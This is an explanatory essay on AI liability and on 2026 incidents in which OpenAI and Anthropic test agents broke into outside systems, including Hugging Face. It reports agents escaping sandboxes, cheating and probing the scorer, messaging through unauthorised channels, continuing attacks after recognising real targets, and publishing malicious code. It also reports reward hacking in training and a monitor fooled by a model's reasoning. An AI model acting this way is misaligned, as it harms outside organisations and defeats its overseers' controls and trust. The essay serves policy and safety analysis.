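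There is a case for this, because a doctor can check an answer that a patient can't. But it could make the doctor Elish's moral crumple zone, held responsible for errors that nobody could spot from the outside. The bill would not have helped OpenAI against the Raines, since no professional was involved. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. A California bill, SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would have given developers a defence against injury suits if a private safety body had certified them.

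Other lawmakers want the reverse. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and restrict the use of contracts to avoid liability, but it has not passed either. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

### Criminals, governments and continuing control

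Misuse deserves much of the attention it gets. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers told Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing, and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, by Anthropic's estimate. These are the company's own figures, and it sells security tools, but there is little doubt that criminals and governments use these models. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen is misusing it, and refusing to help is a sensible remedy.

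An AI developer can do far more about such people than a gun maker can. Gun companies counted eight steps between their own acts and a shooting in Mexico, whereas Adam Raine exchanged every message directly with OpenAI's computers. A developer that runs its own service can refuse a request, end a conversation, close an account or change the model for everyone overnight. It has as much control over its service as Snowflake had over logins, and it can also read what users type. Of the four questions set out for each industry, who could have prevented the harm matters most here.

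Using that power has drawbacks, because a company that watches for danger must read private conversations and will make mistakes. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else. It would correctly flag about 1.1 million people and wrongly flag about 4 million, so roughly four out of five warnings would be false. Showing all of them a helpline number does little harm, but calling the police or their parents could do a great deal, so the response should depend on how certain the company is. The Raines' allegation is easier to judge because it concerns more than 200 flags on one person.

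Some developers give up this control by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can run it on their own computer. They then can't see what people do with the model or withdraw it, which puts them in a position much closer to a gun maker's. Meta supplies a safety filter for its Llama models, but anyone who downloads a model can leave the filter out.

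## AI agents in 2026: harm without a misusing user

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No customer or criminal had asked them to. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises to solve inside its own research systems, and they left those systems to look for ways to pass the test.

Cases like this suggest that the older industries' defence cannot work for AI agents. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

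1. To blame a user, a company needs a person whose wrong act comes between the company and the harm.
2. An AI agent can do harm without any such person.
3. For that kind of harm, there is therefore no user to blame.

The first premise fits the gun industry, but other industries blamed people for much less than a wrong act. Purdue pointed to patients who were susceptible to addiction. Snowflake pointed to customers who had not turned on two-step login, though those customers were the victims. An AI company could do the same, because some systems that agents entered in 2026 had weak passwords, and Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed on the public internet. OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned these lapses but did not offer them as an excuse.

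The second premise depends on what happened in each case.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the test, chose the tasks and switched off some safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the breach on July 21, it described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. It gave a fuller explanation on August 26 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reporting that the agents cheated, kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated through unauthorised channels, and adopted one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

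The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to cheat, but they reasoned as if the scorer would check how they got the answers. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

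None of this looks like malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents declined to take part, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical".

People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents' activity. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out a shared system. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and the next day agents found a new way to reach the internet. OpenAI blamed its escalation procedures rather than the on-call staff.

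METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI's controls failed. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools, which they said were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said it had not withheld anything else important to the conclusions. METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs.

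The second premise holds here, since no outsider's wrongful act came between OpenAI and the harm. But OpenAI was itself the agents' user. The case shows that when a developer uses its own agents, it has no separate user to blame.

The case also comes from a laboratory. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems under ChatGPT's normal settings. That figure comes from the company's own simulations, but it is a reason not to assume that customers' agents behave like those in the test.

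### Anthropic's misconfiguration

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, had left the connection open.

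Anthropic judged the breaches "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The same account included evidence against that judgement. One model, Opus 4.7, kept attacking a company after identifying it as real in its written reasoning. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it.

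A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a security failure and two alignment problems. On September 9, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it had written. Anthropic had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It also disclosed a fourth breach, from January, that its first search had missed.

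In July, blaming a "misconfiguration" served some of the same purpose as blaming users does in older industries. It identified a single cause outside the model and a simple remedy, closing the connection. The explanation also persisted after Anthropic changed its mind. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article on the September assessment, says that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". That is accurate, since the models had no barrier to break, but it leaves out what they did once online.

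However, a carmaker that blames a driver moves responsibility outside the company, whereas a misconfigured test is the fault of the company and its contractor. Anthropic said it would plan its repairs as if the responsibility were its own. The misconfiguration was a real cause, because sealed systems would have prevented all four breaches, but so would models that stopped when they saw signs of a real target. As in the Pennsylvania factory records of 1953, a fair entry needs to list both causes.

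The UK government's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. It had given the model internet access on purpose, which makes it harder to attribute every such incident to configuration.

| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's four breaches | UK AI Security Institute's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Anthropic, with tests built by Irregular | The institute |
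| Internet access | Restricted, but the agents got around the limits | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Criminal or careless customer | None | None | None |
| Model went beyond what the testers intended | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Internet access differs in each column, so no single access setting explains all three. But all the models were doing hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and the table cannot show how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

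METR agreed in September to investigate Anthropic's breaches, with access to transcripts and staff. Its November 5 report on Anthropic was a separate study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

### Training a model and educating a driver

When an AI agent oversteps by itself, there is no misusing user to fine, imprison or reach with a safety campaign. Developers can train the model instead. OpenAI, for example, now rewards models for stopping when a task is broken. This training is a design remedy, but like driver education, it may not prepare the model for every situation.

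Training an AI model should in some ways work better than a driving course. A developer can train a model once and copy the result to every agent, and can put the old and new versions through the same situation many times, which nobody can do with drivers. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 breach, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30 percent. Anthropic does not know how well the simulation predicts real behaviour, and 30 percent is still far too high.

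Training can also teach a model to get around the limits it is given. OpenAI found that attempts to get around the limits of a task became more common during one of the training runs behind its main Hugging Face model, because such attempts sometimes earned a reward. Anthropic tested the same idea by training a model on 80 exercises that could be passed by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and the version without this training did not go nearly as far.

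The prospect of getting caught didn't restrain OpenAI's agents either. They expected the scorer to disqualify cheats, so hundreds of them worked on ways to make cheating look legitimate.

AI agents also differ from cars in that the "driver" changes with every new model. In July Anthropic saw a hopeful pattern, because its newest model was the only one to stop when it realised that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran that transcript in September, the model usually continued the attack, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Anthropic also considered the conduct of Mythos 5 more worrying than that of Opus 4.7, an older model. Evidence about the 1968 collapsible steering column accumulated because the design worked the same way for as long as it was in production, whereas a good record for one AI model is weaker evidence about the next.

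### Counting near misses

Safety officials could judge door locks and seat belts because thousands of people a year had the same kinds of crashes. Rare catastrophes do not provide enough cases for this. Suppose agents complete a million tasks without a disaster. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million. If companies then ran a billion similar tasks a year, that record would be consistent with up to 3,000 disasters a year.

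Public AI incident databases can't fill this gap because they depend on what companies and journalists reveal. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the breaches to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. The entry is dated September 1, eight days before Anthropic revised that explanation and added the January breach. A tally of causes based on such entries would partly reflect companies' first explanations.

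Near misses are more common than disasters and can show how a disaster might happen. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and other hazards from pilots and air traffic controllers, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for honest mistakes that they report. OpenAI had comparable material in its logs by late May, six weeks before the attack, but nobody outside the company could learn from it.

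Heinrich made an early case for studying near misses. He estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. That ratio is as hard to verify as his 88 percent, and it can mislead because small mishaps often have different causes from disasters. A million wrong chatbot answers would reveal little about agents breaking into computers. Useful near misses resemble the feared disaster, as when an agent reaches the internet against its instructions and does nothing there.

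California began requiring large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state in January 2026. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach caused neither, though a separate clause on models that deceive their developers might cover some of the agents' conduct. To cover near misses, a reporting rule would have to apply before anyone is hurt.

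Somebody also has to look for these incidents. The January breach had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained in a letter to the company that nothing suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches that were known earlier. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

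### Is the split between misuse and accident misleading?

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents is a mistake, because both labels cover only the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved unexpectedly. They proposed a third category, structural risk, for dangers that come from the surrounding situation, such as competition between companies or countries.

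David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, attacked the split between "accident" and "misuse" more bluntly in a 2023 post. He argued that "accident" suggests a mishap nobody chose, but a developer might release a system it knows could go wrong, because its rivals are about to release theirs. "Misuse" suggests that AI is safe in the right hands. Choosing between the two words can therefore hide developers' decisions.

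Anthropic's account of its training supports Krueger. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing training exercises faster than its systems could check them, and reward hacks and broken tasks were getting through. It then froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the exercises as flawed. Calling the later breaches accidents would leave out both the pace Anthropic had chosen and the month-long freeze.

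Defenders of the split reply that it is only meant to show whether anybody wanted the harm, which matters when choosing a remedy. Checking customers' identities may stop a fraudster, but it would have done nothing about agents in OpenAI's own laboratory. The reply is sound on that narrow question and compatible with Krueger's point, because a developer can be reckless whether or not a criminal is involved.

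In many cases, both the user and the product will contribute to the harm. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out. Lemkin had given the agent work to do and access to the data, but he had also told it to make no more changes. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, so that the same mistake would destroy only test data.

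The user's order may also be criminal. Suppose a thief tells an agent to steal one company's customer list, and the agent shuts down a hospital's computers on the way. The thief is to blame for the theft, and arguably for the hospital too, since he started the agent. But if the developer knew that its agents tended to ignore limits, the thief's crime doesn't explain why this agent went so far beyond his order. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised organisations using agents that two companies' disclosures did not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

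### Who pays when the agent acted alone

A company that cannot blame a user might try to blame the AI system. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for wrong advice its website chatbot had given a customer about refunds. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it.

California has barred that defence by statute since January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law applies to a business that uses an agent as well as to the developer that made it, but it does not make either automatically liable. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else, including the user, so the statute would not stop OpenAI from arguing misuse in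 the Raine case.

A victim must therefore still prove that the developer was careless or its product defective. Hugging Face would have a good deal of evidence of carelessness if it sued OpenAI, since OpenAI has published a list of the warnings it missed. Criminal law fits less well, because the main US hacking statute covers people who break in intentionally, and apparently nobody at OpenAI intended a break-in.

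The harder case is a developer that takes every reasonable precaution and still loses control of an agent. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm anyway. Courts already apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities. A company that sets off explosives, for example, pays for its neighbours' broken windows however careful it was. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI the same way, because a developer should bear the cost of the risks it creates, including those that remain after it has been careful.

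Weil also proposed extra damages for near misses. Suppose a breach costs its victim $10 million but had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster that cost $1 trillion. No company could pay for that disaster. If the developer pays only the $10 million, it ignores an expected loss of $1 billion, a hundred times as much. Weil wants courts to charge for that risk while the developer is still in business.

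The difficulty is that nobody knows the one-in-1,000 figure for any real incident, so a jury would have to guess it from competing experts. Strict liability for dangerous activities also mainly covers physical harm, not stolen data. And if developers had to pay regardless of what their customers did, they would be liable for crimes they could not prevent, which is the problem gun makers raised. Weil's argument works best for agents that a developer runs itself, because the developer then controls the model, the task and the surroundings.

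### Barriers that do not depend on the cause

A car door latch keeps people inside whether the driver was drunk, asleep or hit by somebody else. Limits on an agent's access can work the same way. A system that can't reach the internet can't attack an outside company, whether a criminal gave the order, a contractor made a mistake or the model misread its task. In the Haddon matrix, the spring repairs to Anthropic's exercises belong to the period before the event, and sealed networks to the period during it. OpenAI's new rule, which applies after the first sign of trouble, requires staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

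No single barrier was enough to contain agents in 2026. Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, an isolated computer for running agents, but the agents found unknown flaws in it. OpenAI had also built software that monitors models' written reasoning, but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though the company improved the software with the benefit of hindsight.

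Several barriers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of three barriers failed once in 100 attempts, and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. That estimate can be too optimistic for an agent, which may look for a way around the next barrier once it gets past one. The barriers can also share a weakness. When Anthropic tried new monitoring software on the Mythos 5 transcript, the software missed the breach because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was a simulation. A blocked network connection doesn't have this weakness because it works regardless of what the model writes.

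Such limits make agents less useful. An agent that can't log in, send messages or change files is safe, but it can't book a flight. Developers also can't impose the limits on models whose weights they have published, so organisations that agents might attack need defences of their own. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and stopped it, after the agents had taken credentials and some private data. It began containing the damage before it knew whose agents they were or what they were looking for.
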